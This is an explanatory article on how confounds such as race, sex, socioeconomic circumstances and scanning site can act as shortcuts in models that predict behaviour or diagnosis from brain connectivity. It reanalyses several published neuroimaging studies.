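A pure race shortcut could account for all the accuracy in the 2024 paper, but the match doesn't prove that it did. A model that got half its accuracy from race and half from something truly related to achievement could also explain 8%. A direct test would add connectivity to the race-only model. If connectivity helps only by revealing race, the RMSE should stay at 13.91. Orlichenko and colleagues report results for each input separately but not for the two together.

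The 2023 results fit the calculation less well. In that sample, predicting achievement from race alone would have given an RMSE of about 13.95, the typical spread within the two groups, even if race were identified perfectly. With 85% accuracy in identifying race, the RMSE would have been about 14.5. The connectivity model's RMSE was 13.6, lower than any race detector could achieve. At face value, connectivity must also have carried some information about differences in achievement within the groups.

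There are more ordinary explanations. The study reports its best full model, and picking the best of several results tends to overstate performance. Only 733 of the 830 people in the sample appear in the race analysis, so the whole-sample model may have included nearly a hundred people from neither group. In the larger 2024 subset, all three connectivity models did worse than the race label. The later figures deserve more weight, but the 13.6 figure is a reason not to call the effect purely a shortcut.

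### Was the within-group test fair?

The within-group models also had much less data. Training used 80% of each sample, which is about 586 people for the whole group of 733, 326 for the White group and 261 for the Black group. When a signal is spread thinly over thousands of connections and the sample is small, a ridge model's R² on new people rises roughly in proportion to the number of people it was trained on. A real within-group R² of 0.05 could therefore fall to 0.02 or 0.03 with half the data. An R² that small would lower the RMSE by only about 0.2 points, and in the 2024 paper the RMSEs of the connectivity models had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across the 20 random splits. The within-group test could easily have missed an effect of this size.

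Scores also vary less within a group than across the whole sample, so a null model that predicts each group's mean has an RMSE of about 14, compared with 15.1 for one that predicts the whole-sample mean. This modest difference has a large effect on R². A model with an RMSE of 13.6 has an R² of 0.19 against the whole-sample null model, but only 0.05 against the group-mean null model. R² could therefore have fallen by three-quarters without the predictions getting any worse.

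The test fairly safely rules out a strong relationship between connectivity and achievement. If connectivity explained 19% of the variance within each group, the RMSE would be about 12.6, and even half the data should have been enough to show some of that improvement. Orlichenko and colleagues cautiously conclude that connectivity has a very small effect on achievement in healthy children, if it has any.

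A fairer control would be to train on mixed samples of the same size as each single group. For instance, the team could repeatedly draw 326 people from both groups, in the original proportions, and compare the results with those for the 326 Black participants. If the mixed samples still gave an R² well above zero and the single group did not, the smaller sample size could not explain the difference. The team could also keep all 733 people, subtract each group's mean score (calculated from the training data) and train one model on what is left, but this assumes that one set of weights suits both groups.

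Other work on the PNC is open to the same shortcut. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* (2024) lists the WRAT among the three PNC measures that resting connectivity predicted best. The researchers had regressed age and sex out of the scores, but this leaves the difference between Black and White participants in place. In *Task-induced brain state manipulation improves prediction of individual traits* (2018), Greene, Gao and colleagues found that predictions from resting connectivity explained 8.6% of the variance in WRAT scores, compared with 10.4% for connectivity during an emotion task and 17.9% during a memory task. They checked for the effects of head motion, scan length and missing brain coverage, but these checks don't rule out a race shortcut. Race is unlikely to account for all of the 17.9%, since even a perfect race label explained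 only 16% in the 2024 subset. The comparison is rough because Greene and colleagues measured variance explained as a squared rank correlation, which ignores errors in the level or spread of the predictions.

### Grip strength and sex

Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, wanted a brain-based measure of strength that could help doctors tell whether a patient's weakness comes from the muscles or the nervous system. They used dominant-hand grip strength from 1,045 HCP participants, scored so that 100 is the national average and 15 points is one standard deviation. They trained models on 970 people and tested them on 75 others, each from a different family.

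Only one of their models used functional connectivity, measured at rest between 122 brain regions. The others used grey matter, white matter, and brain activity while participants tapped the fingers of one hand, and a combined model used all of these models' predictions. Every model predicted strength better than chance, with an R² between 0.108 and 0.536. The team then corrected for sex by subtracting the average for each person's sex from every brain feature and strength score. The R² fell to between −0.038 and 0.075.

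Men in the test sample averaged 126.1 on strength and women 109.0, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 5.2. By the formula used for race, sex alone explains 67.5% of the variance in strength. Weber and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it would have outperformed all their brain models, including the combined one.

The calculation for an imperfect detector also applies here. Weber and colleagues trained the same types of model to classify sex, so we know each model's accuracy, a. The third column below shows (2a − 1)² × 0.675, the R² we would expect when predicting strength from each type of brain data if the model detected only sex.

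| Brain data | Strength R² | Expected from detecting sex | Strength R² after correcting for sex | Sex accuracy | Sex accuracy after correcting for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| White matter | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| Resting connectivity | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 89.3% | 57.3% |
| Left-hand task | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 68.0% | 58.7% |
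| Right-hand task | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 78.7% | 61.3% |
| Combined | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 93.3% | 69.3% |

Five of the six results are within 0.06 of the expected value. The sixth, the right-hand task, predicted strength only half as well as expected from its accuracy in detecting sex. With 75 test participants, each accuracy has a standard error of about three to five percentage points, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, detecting sex is enough to explain most of the original performance.

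In the much larger UK Biobank, grey matter could hardly predict grip strength once sex was regressed out. *Confounder control in biomedicine necessitates conceptual considerations beyond statistical evaluations*, by Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, reports that without this correction, predicted and actual strength correlated at 0.64 using grey matter and 0.58 using functional connectivity. Switching the grey matter model to a non-linear algorithm also gave 0.58, so the choice of confounds mattered far more than the choice of brain data or algorithm. However, the corrected model used grey matter, so it is only indirect evidence about connectivity.

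### Why correcting in both directions settles little

The last two columns of the table show the reverse analysis. When Weber and colleagues removed the part of the brain features that grip strength could predict, sex accuracy fell from 68–93.3% to 57.3–69.3%. This drop does not necessarily mean that the sex classifiers had been detecting strength, even though the strength models had been detecting sex.

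But both drops would occur even if only one of these explanations were true. Suppose a brain pattern is related to sex, and is related to strength only because men are stronger on average. Write r(B,S) for the pattern's correlation with sex and r(G,S) for the correlation between grip strength and sex. The pattern's correlation with grip is then r(B,S) × r(G,S). Subtracting the part of the pattern that grip predicts leaves a covariance with sex of

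r(B,S) × [1 − r(G,S)²]

In the training sample, sex explained about 54% of the variance in grip strength, so r(G,S)² is about 0.54. Correcting for strength therefore leaves only about 46% of the pattern's covariance with sex, even though strength had no separate link with the brain. By the same algebra, if the pattern were related to sex only through strength, correcting for sex would remove more than half of the strength signal.

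The results after each correction are more informative. If brain data predict strength only because both are related to sex, they should predict nothing about strength after the correction for sex, but should still predict sex after the correction for strength. The grey and white matter results fit this pattern. The connectivity results look more like the opposite. After the correction for sex, the model still explained 7% of the variance in strength, significantly more than chance. After the correction for strength, its accuracy for sex was no longer significantly above chance, though its AUC was still 0.67, so some information about sex had survived. The test included only 75 people, too few to settle whether sex explains the link between connectivity and strength.

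Cleaner estimates would not settle the causes. Weber and colleagues suggest that muscle mass could mediate the relationship between sex and brain size, if men have larger brains partly to support larger muscles. Komeyer and colleagues point out that sex and grip strength share much of their biology, so removing the effect of one may remove part of what a researcher wants to study. *Different cortical connectivities in human females and males* reports that, among more than 36,000 UK Biobank participants, women had weaker connectivity in many regions involved in touch and in planning movement. Correcting for sex is appropriate if those connections only reflect body size, but it discards part of the mechanism if they help produce force.

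To separate strength from sex, Weber and colleagues propose scanning people before and after a strength-training programme, which would change their strength but not their sex. A model that relies on features related only to sex would predict the same strength both times, even if the participants became stronger.

Scanning people during a task that takes more force than finger tapping might also help. UC Riverside (2026) describes a study of 60 older adults, half of them women, who took strength tests during fMRI. After the researchers adjusted for sex and muscle mass, connectivity was still related to grip strength, especially in a network involving the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. This suggests that connectivity carries some information about strength beyond sex, but 60 people is a small sample for a search across the whole brain.

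### Separate models for men and women

A pooled model can also perform worse than models trained within each sex when the sexes have different brain-behaviour mappings, because opposite trends in men and women can cancel out. A shortcut has the opposite effect, making the pooled model look better than the within-sex models.

Greene and colleagues argue that this happens with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which they measured with a matrix-reasoning test. Their method selects the connections that correlate with the score in the training data, adds up their strengths, and fits a line relating that sum to the score. They trained it on everyone and then on each sex separately. The table gives the percentage of variance explained, again as a squared rank correlation. The last column averages the results for the two sexes, weighted by the number of people in each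 group.

| Dataset and task | Everyone | Male participants | Female participants | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP, memory task | 10.6% | 20.3% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| PNC, memory task | 12.3% | 9.7% | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| PNC, emotion task | 9.9% | 4.0% | 11.8% | 8.4% |

The 20.3% is striking because it comes from a within-group test, where sex can't have helped, and from a model trained on less than half of the pooled sample. Adding sex to the pooled model did not improve it. This addition only lets the model raise or lower all its predictions for one sex, which would not help if the two sexes needed different weights.

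But the same model explained almost nothing in women, and on average the separate models did no better than the pooled ones in any of these three comparisons. In the PNC memory task, the separate models did worse for both sexes, as expected if the mappings were similar and the models only had less data. The comparison is also slightly uneven because Greene and colleagues used a looser threshold for selecting connections in the separate models.

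The study's best evidence that connectivity maps to intelligence differently in men and women is a pattern that appeared in both datasets. The memory task gave better predictions than the emotion task for male participants, and the reverse was true for female participants. All four differences were statistically significant. This suggests that the most useful task depends on sex, but it does not establish that opposite brain patterns predict intelligence in men and women. The pattern could also arise if a task produced clearer differences between individuals, or less noisy connectivity, in one sex.

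Two later studies found much in common between the sexes. *Shared functional connections within and between cortical networks predict cognitive abilities* reports that models trained on 392 HCP adults of both sexes predicted crystallised abilities, which depend on accumulated knowledge, about equally well in men and women. In *Brain-based predictions of psychiatric illness-linked behaviors across the sexes*, Dhamala, Ooi and colleagues (2023) trained separate models on 2,689 boys and 2,571 girls from ABCD to predict 17 measures of emotional and behavioural problems. Many of the models also worked on the other sex, and those trained on girls generally predicted aggression and rule-breaking better in boys than in girls.

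That result is hard to explain if connectivity relates to behaviour in entirely different ways in boys and girls. Dhamala and colleagues suggest that the relationship may be stronger in boys, or that boys' scores may be less noisy. They also found that models trained on boys' outward-directed problems, such as aggression, predicted withdrawn and depressed behaviour in girls but not in boys, so similar connectivity may go with different behaviour in each sex. The predictions were weak throughout, with significant within-sex correlations between 0.07 and 0.15, so they leave most of the variation between children unexplained.

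Brain connectivity may still relate to grip strength differently in men and women. Weber and colleagues subtracted each sex's averages but trained one model on everybody, so patterns that predicted strength in opposite directions in men and women could have cancelled out. Training a separate model for each sex would test this. Orlichenko and colleagues ran the equivalent test for school achievement by training separate models on Black and White participants. If differences in how connectivity relates to achievement had been the main problem, those models should have predicted achievement better than the pooled one, but neither usefully beat its null model.

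## Does race stand in for socioeconomic circumstances?

A model that predicts school achievement by detecting race must be using a signal in the brain data that correlates with racial label. Living conditions are an obvious candidate for the source of that signal, since Han and colleagues found that largely the same connections predicted income and race. If living conditions are the source, the race shortcut in the Philadelphia achievement models is at least partly a socioeconomic shortcut, and similar shortcuts should appear among people of the same race.

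The most extensive evidence comes from *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, 2026), a study of children in ABCD. It concludes that connectivity is more closely related to a child's socioeconomic circumstances than to anything else on a list of 649 variables, and that models trained to predict IQ exploit this. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is probably right in part, but a socioeconomic shortcut alone can't easily explain the study's own results.

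### Ranking 649 variables

The team used a split of the ABCD sample into two halves matched on site, age, sex, ethnicity, parental education, family income and three other variables, with siblings kept in the same half. After they dropped children with less than five minutes of scanning without head motion, 2,316 remained in the discovery set and 2,263 in the replication set. Each child's matrix contained the 55,278 connections between 333 brain regions.

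They correlated every connection with each of the 649 variables, which ranged from screen time to personality and medical history, and ranked the variables by their strongest correlations. Of the top 40, 37 were socioeconomic and the other three concerned sleep and screen time. The social and economic part of the Child Opportunity Index (called neighbourhood opportunity below), which rates the area where a child lives rather than the child's own family, ranked first. Its strongest correlation with a single connection was 0.24. IQ, the team's name for the total score on a battery of cognitive tests, ranked 59th, with a strongest correlation of 0.16.

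Socioeconomic variables again made up 37 of the top 40 in the replication set, at the two-year follow-up, and in a larger sample of 7,620 children that included those who had moved too much in the scanner. This count exaggerates their lead somewhat, because the list contained several overlapping indices of neighbourhood conditions, and if one ranks high, its near-duplicates will too.

The team then trained ridge models on the discovery set, using all the connections together, compressed into a few dozen components. In the replication set, predicted and actual neighbourhood opportunity correlated at 0.40. The correlation for IQ was slightly lower, at 0.32 to 0.36 depending on the analysis. Cameron (2026), in *Children's zip codes change their brains*, quotes the senior author, Nico Dosenbach, as saying that socioeconomic status came out ahead "by like a million miles", which these figures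 don't support.

Squaring 0.40 gives 16%, the share of the variation in neighbourhood opportunity that connectivity can predict. Mesa (2026), in *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage*, reverses this, presenting 16% as the share of the variation in functional connectivity that socioeconomic differences account for, and the paper itself uses similar wording. Neighbourhood opportunity explains at most about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in any single connection.

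### Changing who is in the training data

Neighbourhood opportunity and IQ correlated at 0.31 in ABCD, and brain connectivity carries information about opportunity, so a model could use opportunity as a shortcut to predict IQ. To test whether IQ models do this, the team first trained them on children from different kinds of neighbourhood.

They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted mix of connections and the weighted mix of cognitive test scores that correlate most strongly with each other. They tested every model on 579 children from the replication set who came from the full range of neighbourhoods. The figures are correlations between the two mixes in those test children:

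| Training children | Number | Correlation in the test children |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of neighbourhoods | 579 | 0.30 |
| High-opportunity neighbourhoods only | 579 | 0.01 |
| Low-opportunity neighbourhoods only | 579 | 0.30 |

The models trained on better-off children failed completely. The team matched the distribution of IQ between the training and test children in all three cases, so a lack of variation in IQ can't explain the failure. Sample size can't explain it either, because training on all 2,316 discovery children raised the full-range result only to 0.35.

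In the second test, the team trained 5,400 models on 500 children each, gradually widening the samples from only the best-off neighbourhoods to the full range, and tested every model on the 2,263 replication children. Among the best-off children, opportunity and IQ correlated slightly, at 0.08, and models trained on them had an accuracy of 0.03 for IQ. As the training samples took in poorer neighbourhoods, the correlation rose to 0.31 and accuracy rose to 0.23. The models predicted IQ only when the correlation was above 0.10. Accuracy also rose, from 0.03 to about 0.20, when the team tested ABCD models on 877 adults from the HCP.

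Two controls suggest that not every way of narrowing the training sample would have reduced accuracy as much. Accuracy did not change when the training sample started with children who had few psychiatric symptoms and gradually added the rest. Models trained on girls predicted boys' IQ with an accuracy of 0.31, and models trained on boys predicted girls' IQ with an accuracy of 0.29.

Models of neighbourhood opportunity were also much more robust than models of IQ. Their accuracy stayed above 0.20 even when every child in the training sample had an IQ over 110. In training samples where opportunity and IQ correlated at less than 0.10, accuracy was 0.19 for opportunity and 0.01 for IQ.

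The low-opportunity result is slightly harder to explain by the shortcut, since those children also came from a limited range of neighbourhoods. The shortcut would work only if opportunity and IQ were still correlated among them. That is plausible, because the opportunity scores have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top (the median is a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean), so the low-opportunity group probably covers a wider range of conditions than the high-opportunity group.

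Another possible explanation is that connectivity is related to IQ among poorer children and hardly at all among richer ones. That would be a difference in brain-behaviour mapping rather than a shortcut. Marek's team compares its result to the Scarr-Rowe effect in genetics, in which the heritability of IQ depends on socioeconomic status. That comparison fits different mappings at least as well as it fits a shortcut.

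For the third test, the team trained ridge models to predict IQ in 500 rounds, each using 500 children. They compared each model's output with both IQ and neighbourhood opportunity in the 2,263 replication children. The output tracked opportunity more closely than IQ, whereas models trained to predict opportunity tracked their own target more closely. The team concludes that the IQ models learn the shortcut better than the target.

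### How accurate could a pure shortcut be?

Predicting opportunity better than IQ is a weaker result than it sounds, because a pure shortcut would have to predict opportunity *much* better than IQ. As with race and achievement, the two correlations multiply. A model that detected opportunity as well as the best one in the study, and was related to IQ in no other way, would correlate with IQ at

0.40 × 0.31 ≈ 0.12

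The reported accuracy for IQ was 0.36, three times as high. In terms of variance explained, it is 13% against 1.5%.

Models trained on 500 children from the full range of neighbourhoods made predictions that correlated with IQ at 0.23. Opportunity correlated with IQ at 0.31, so to predict IQ this well through opportunity alone, the models' output would have to correlate with opportunity at 0.23/0.31, or 0.74. No model in the study came close to that.

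This comparison treats the index as a perfect measure of a child's circumstances, which it isn't. Two children on the same street can have very different family incomes, and the index gives them the same score. Suppose that the index correlates at ρ with the circumstances that really matter, and that its errors are unrelated to the brain and to IQ. Both correlations in the sum are then too low by a factor of ρ, and the accuracy of a pure shortcut becomes

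(0.40/ρ) × (0.31/ρ) = 0.124/ρ²

With ρ at 0.8, a pure shortcut gives 0.19. To reach 0.36, ρ would have to be about 0.59, meaning the index captured only a third of the variation in children's actual circumstances. Those circumstances would also have to correlate with IQ at 0.53, and connectivity would have to predict them at 0.68. That seems unlikely, because family income and parental education, which describe each child's own household, correlated with IQ at only 0.34.

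A socioeconomic shortcut could therefore explain much of the accuracy in predicting IQ, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless the index measures socioeconomic circumstances very poorly.

### What adjustment removed and what it left

When the team adjusted for neighbourhood opportunity, the accuracy of the ridge models for IQ fell from 0.36 to 0.23, which is close to the expected value. If a model's output correlates at 0.36 with IQ and 0.40 with opportunity, its correlation with the part of IQ that can't be predicted from opportunity should be about 0.25. Accuracy for opportunity fell less, from 0.39 to 0.31, when the team adjusted for IQ.

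The size of the drop depends on the method. In a December 2025 preprint, Marek, Donohue and colleagues also used a simpler model that adds up the connections related to IQ, and adjustment halved that model's accuracy from 0.26 to 0.13. Adjustment affected single connections more, weakening 95% of their associations with IQ and leaving about 70% no longer statistically significant.

The team also chose test children among whom opportunity and IQ were uncorrelated, repeatedly training on 4,529 children and testing on 50. A model that relied only on neighbourhood opportunity should fail to predict IQ in these children, but accuracy was 0.24 for IQ (and 0.30 for opportunity). This is the clearest evidence against a pure shortcut, at least one based on this index.

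After adjustment, the correlation is 0.23, which is weak but more than half of the original 0.36, so it is odd that some accounts of the study describe the link between IQ and the brain as gone. Cameron reports that any associations between cognition and the brain disappeared after adjustment. In the university's press release, *Socioeconomic factors linked to lasting imprint in kids' brains*, Ballard and Schneider (2026) quote the study's first author as concluding that "IQ is not rooted in neurobiology". Even a failure to predict IQ scores from one kind of scan would not show that the brain has nothing to do with them. Dosenbach is more careful in Hamilton (2026), *Socioeconomic factors are becoming 'biologically embedded' in children's brains*, and allows factors such as IQ a small role.

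Any explanation of the remaining 0.23 must also account for the failure of the models trained on better-off children. If connectivity carried a signal for IQ that was unrelated to social conditions and the same in all children, those models should have detected some of it. The full-range models lost little accuracy when the training sample shrank to 579, which suggests that the models trained on better-off children should have reached about 0.15 to 0.2, but their accuracy was 0.01.

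The signal that remains after adjustment may still be socioeconomic. Family income, for example, varies within neighbourhoods, and adjusting for the neighbourhood leaves that variation in place. Income may vary less, or matter less, in the best-off areas, which would explain why models trained there detected nothing. Alternatively, as raised above, connectivity may be related to IQ mainly among poorer children. Adjusting for the index, family income and parental education together would help to separate these explanations, since a leftover socioeconomic signal should shrink further.

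### Confound or cause?

So far, neighbourhood opportunity has played the part of a common cause. It could also affect the scores *through* the brain:

opportunity → sleep → connectivity → IQ score

Adjusting for opportunity would then remove a real mechanism along with any shortcut. Parents' health and abilities may affect both where the family can afford to live and how the child does on tests, so adjusting for neighbourhood could also remove differences that the neighbourhood did not cause.

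Marek's team argues that neighbourhood affects the brain through sleep and stress, mainly because of which brain regions are involved. The connections related to opportunity were concentrated in regions that handle movement and the senses, with much less involvement of the frontal and parietal regions used for reasoning. The map for opportunity correlated strongly with the maps for sleep duration (0.86), screen time (0.80) and IQ (0.72).

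The team then took the pattern that was most common across all 649 maps, which was nearly identical to the one for opportunity, and compared it with maps from other kinds of research:

| Comparison map | Correlation with the common pattern |
|---|---|
| Effects of a stimulant drug | 0.49 |
| Sleep, from electrical recordings of the brain | 0.44 |
| Receptors for norepinephrine, a chemical involved in alertness | 0.34 |
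| Working memory, reasoning and cognitive control tasks | −0.15 to −0.17 |

The map for a separate measure of childhood stress, which combined abuse, neglect and problems at home, correlated with the opportunity map at 0.50. Adjusting IQ for opportunity lowered the IQ map's correlation with the stimulant map from 0.42 to −0.08 and raised its correlation with the reasoning map from −0.04 to 0.16. In Ballard and Schneider's release, Dosenbach says that a child from a poorer background has a "tired and stressed brain", not a less clever one.

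The explanation is reasonable, but similar maps are only indirect evidence. The regions that are active while people reason may not be the ones whose resting connectivity differs between high and low scorers, so an IQ map in unexpected regions does not prove confounding. The comparison with sleep is also weaker than in the preprint, which gave that correlation as 0.95. Cortical thickness did not show the same concentration in motor and sensory regions, although it predicted opportunity (0.36) almost as well as connectivity did.

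It is also unclear how long the brain differences last. In Mesa's article, Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who was not involved in the study, points out that connectivity changes over time while thickness is more stable, so the stronger link with connectivity may reflect a temporary state. When he scanned himself repeatedly over a year, the largest changes were in motor and sensory regions and depended on whether he had had caffeine. The gap between 0.40 and 0.36 is small, so this is fairly weak evidence. Children who slept badly the night before may be drowsier in the scanner, which could affect connectivity, but it is harder to see how one bad night could thin the cortex.

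Cameron reports the idea that poorer children may score lower on IQ tests because they are tired and stressed when they take them. If so, tiredness would affect both the brain scan and the score, and a model that detected it could legitimately predict the score. But it would be wrong to interpret that prediction as a measure of the child's lasting ability.

The team acknowledges that its data can't establish causes and calls for trials that follow the same children while improving their sleep or reducing their stress. If socioeconomic circumstances affect connectivity through sleep, better sleep should shift a child's connectivity towards the pattern found in better-off neighbourhoods, even if the family doesn't move.

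Outside researchers have mostly taken the study as a warning about earlier work. Theodore Satterthwaite, a psychiatrist who co-wrote an accompanying commentary, says in Hamilton's report that some studies linking cognitive performance to the brain "may require re-evaluation" because accounting for socioeconomic status could weaken or overturn their findings.

### What this says about race

The socioeconomic pattern does not depend on racial differences. Marek's team found a similar motor and sensory map for income in 32,572 UK Biobank adults aged 40 to 69. About 95% were White, so differences between racial groups are very unlikely to have produced it. A model could therefore use a socioeconomic shortcut even in a sample of one race, and recording only race would not reveal it.

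The team also checked genetic ancestry in ABCD, which they summarised with 32 statistical components. For each component, they trained models of neighbourhood opportunity on children whose values fell within a restricted range. Accuracy did not change. The published result is an average over all 32 components, which could hide a drop limited to the one or two that best separate African from European ancestry. However, the preprint also plotted each component separately and came to the same conclusion.

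Both checks test whether the socioeconomic signal reflects race or ancestry, but not whether the racial signal reflects socioeconomic status. The team chose not to train models to predict race, following recommendations from the US National Academies on the use of such categories in research.

Other results suggest that measured socioeconomic status is only part of what race classifiers detect. Models identified race from connectivity with 85% accuracy in the PNC, and with 78% accuracy in the HCP after Han and colleagues had adjusted for education and income. If race and neighbourhood opportunity were perfectly correlated, a model whose output correlated with either at 0.40 would classify people from two equally large groups correctly about 67% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. The actual correlation between race and opportunity is far from perfect, so a model that detected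 only opportunity would be less accurate than that.

The comparison uses results from different datasets and methods, and the index is an imperfect measure, so 0.40 may understate how closely connectivity is related to children's real circumstances. Because measured socioeconomic status leaves out much of people's living conditions, any racial signal that remains after adjusting for it is not evidence of an innate difference.

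The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the PNC, where achievement scores varied with the mother's education as well as with race. The connectivity models that Orlichenko and colleagues trained lost nearly all their accuracy within each racial group, but they could still have used a socioeconomic shortcut there, because its effect would have been too small to notice. If connectivity predicted socioeconomic circumstances with a correlation of 0.40 within each group, and circumstances correlated with achievement at 0.31, as they did with IQ in ABCD, the shortcut would explain 1.5% of the variance in achievement and lower an RMSE of 14 points by about 0.1.

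The larger shortcut in the PNC, which relied on the 13-point difference between the average scores of Black and White participants, could still be mostly socioeconomic. Researchers could test this by comparing Black and White participants whose mothers had the same education, to see how much of the difference in scores remained and whether connectivity still predicted it. Even if connectivity did predict it, socioeconomic status could still be the reason, because mothers with the same education can differ widely in income, savings and neighbourhood.

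## How does the scanning site become a shortcut?

A single hospital can rarely recruit enough people with one diagnosis to train a model, so researchers pool scans from many sites. The sites have different scanners and different participants, and both affect measured connectivity. If the share of patients differs between sites, a model can predict diagnosis by detecting where a scan took place. Site can stand in for sex or race in the same way. For example, if the sites differ in their racial mix, a model trained to predict test scores could use the scanner as an indirect sign of race.

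### What differs between sites

To separate the effects of scanners from those of recruitment, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, sent the same nine healthy men to 12 sites. Differences between sites in these men's average connectivity had to come from the equipment and its settings. The team analysed the scans together with a dataset of 805 patients and controls from nine of the sites, in which more than 30% of connections differed significantly by site. They then estimated how much each factor typically changes a connection (the standard deviation of its effects across all 35,778 connections):

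| Factor | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Individual differences between the nine men | 0.066 |
| Scanner and settings | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment of healthy controls | 0.027 |
| Recruitment of patients | 0.021–0.022 |

On average, scanners affected connectivity more than any of the three diagnoses did. The autism figure may be too high, because all the autistic participants came from one site and the analysis could not separate the effect of autism from the effect of how that site recruited them.

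The most important setting was the phase-encoding direction, which affects how the images distort near the base of the brain, followed by the scanner's maker, the type of receiving coil and the scanner model. A model in which each site recruited from its own subpopulation fitted the data better than one in which all sites recruited from a single population. That comparison used only six sites, but if it is right, scanning more people at the same sites would not make the sites alike.

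Scan length also varies, from 78 to 296 images among the 860 ABIDE participants in Fuentes and Patterson (2026), *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation*. If successive images were independent, the random error in a weak correlation would be about 0.12 for the shortest scan and 0.06 for the longest. Short scans therefore produce more extreme correlations in both directions. The averages stay the same, so a linear model might not detect this difference, but a neural network could learn it.

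### A two-site example

Suppose site A scans 80 patients and 20 controls, and site B scans 20 patients and 80 controls. Connectivity is unrelated to the illness but identifies the site perfectly. A model that labels everyone at A a patient and everyone at B a control is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. Its balanced accuracy is also 80%, compared with 50% for a null model. Even if the model identified the site correctly only 90% of the time, its accuracy would still be 74%. As with other shortcuts, random cross-validation does not reveal the problem.

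Scoring each site separately exposes the shortcut only with a suitable measure, such as balanced accuracy. The model labels everyone at site A a patient, so its accuracy there is still 80%, because 80% of the people are patients. Its balanced accuracy there is 50%, because it gets every patient right and every control wrong.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, ran a similar test on simulated anatomical data from eight sites. In four of the simulated datasets, only site effects linked the brain features to the target, but an ordinary classifier still achieved a balanced accuracy of 75% to 83%.

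Site is a much less useful shortcut to diagnosis in ABIDE, where most sites recruited both autistic people and controls. *Personalized Federated Dictionary Learning for Modeling Heterogeneity in Multi-site fMRI Data* (2025) gives participant counts for four sites, with 186 autistic people and 184 controls in total. Guessing the more common group at each site would be right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for always guessing the more common group overall.

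### Holding out whole sites

Leave-one-site-out testing trains a model on all sites but one, tests it on the remaining site, and repeats this for every site. If the model from the example were tested on a third site, C, it could not use the difference between A and B to tell C's patients from C's controls. It might label nearly everyone at C a patient because C's scanner resembles A's, but its balanced accuracy there would still be about 50%.

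In ABIDE, the stricter test of holding out whole sites lowers performance only slightly. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.724 for autism with random splits and 0.709 with sites held out. That fits the weak link between site and diagnosis, but the comparison is uneven. The random splits used 787 people from 22 sites and trained on two-thirds of them, while the site test excluded the six smallest sites and trained on 15 of the remaining 16 each time. The site test's larger share of training data may have hidden part of the drop. Fuentes and Patterson held out whole sites in five groups and got a lower AUC of 0.646, with a balanced accuracy of 60.5%.

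*Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) reports a much higher average accuracy of 82.0% across 17 held-out ABIDE sites. Some of those sites have so few people that their individual results are very imprecise. At one site, the model classified nine of 11 people correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 48% and 98%.

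Holding out sites also doesn't guard against a shortcut that works at every site, such as head motion if patients move more than controls at all of them.

### Correcting for site with ComBat

Harmonisation means adjusting pooled data to remove differences between sites. The most common method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where it corrects for differences between batches of samples. Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*, describe its location-and-scale model, which for one connection in one person is

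y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the connection's overall average, and Xβ is the effect of any characteristics the researcher wants to preserve, such as age. The site's location effect, γ, moves everyone at that site up or down by the same amount. Its scale effect, δ, stretches or shrinks the remaining individual variation, ε. ComBat estimates these quantities and returns

(y − α − Xβ − γ)/δ + α + Xβ

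Estimates from small sites are unreliable, so ComBat moves each site's γ and δ for a connection towards that site's typical values across all connections, and moves them further when the site has few people.

When site and diagnosis overlap, ComBat can remove part of a real illness effect. Suppose the scanners at sites A and B are now identical and the illness raises a connection by 0.10. Because A has more patients, its average is 0.06 higher than B's. If X leaves out diagnosis, ComBat treats this difference as a scanner effect, lowering everyone at A by 0.03 and raising everyone at B by 0.03. Across the whole sample, the difference between patients and controls shrinks from 0.10 to 0.064. With a 95:5 split instead of 80:20, it would shrink to 0.019.

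Nieto and colleagues found a similar loss in real anatomical scans. They predicted sex from two datasets, one with 95% women and the other with 5%. The AUC fell from 0.97 without harmonisation to 0.70 after ComBat. The higher figure was probably due in part to the model detecting which dataset each scan came from. When every dataset had equal numbers of men and women, the AUC was 0.92 with or without ComBat.

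Researchers can avoid the loss by including diagnosis in X, but ComBat may then create group differences. It has to estimate the effect of the illness by comparing patients and controls within sites, and in the example each site has only 20 people in its smaller group. ComBat then adds any chance difference back into the corrected data as though it were real. Anyone who analyses the corrected data as a single-site sample will be overconfident. If the illness had no effect, a test designed to give 5% false positives would give about 12% with the 80:20 split and 39% with the 95:5 split, ignoring ComBat's rescaling and its adjustment for small sites. Bayer and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of such overconfidence with a simpler correction. If site A had only patients and site B only controls, no one could tell from the data how much of the difference came from the scanner.

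Including diagnosis also means that the correction needs the test participants' diagnoses, which a clinic would not have. The practice continues, and *TSCNet* describes it for ABIDE. *Graph Convolutional Networks Reveal Network-Level Functional Dysconnectivity in Schizophrenia* reports that ComBat raised balanced accuracy at held-out sites from 61.0% to 79.1% and reduced the share of connections that differed between sites among controls from 85.7% to zero. The improvement in accuracy is convincing only if the correction did not use the held-out diagnoses.

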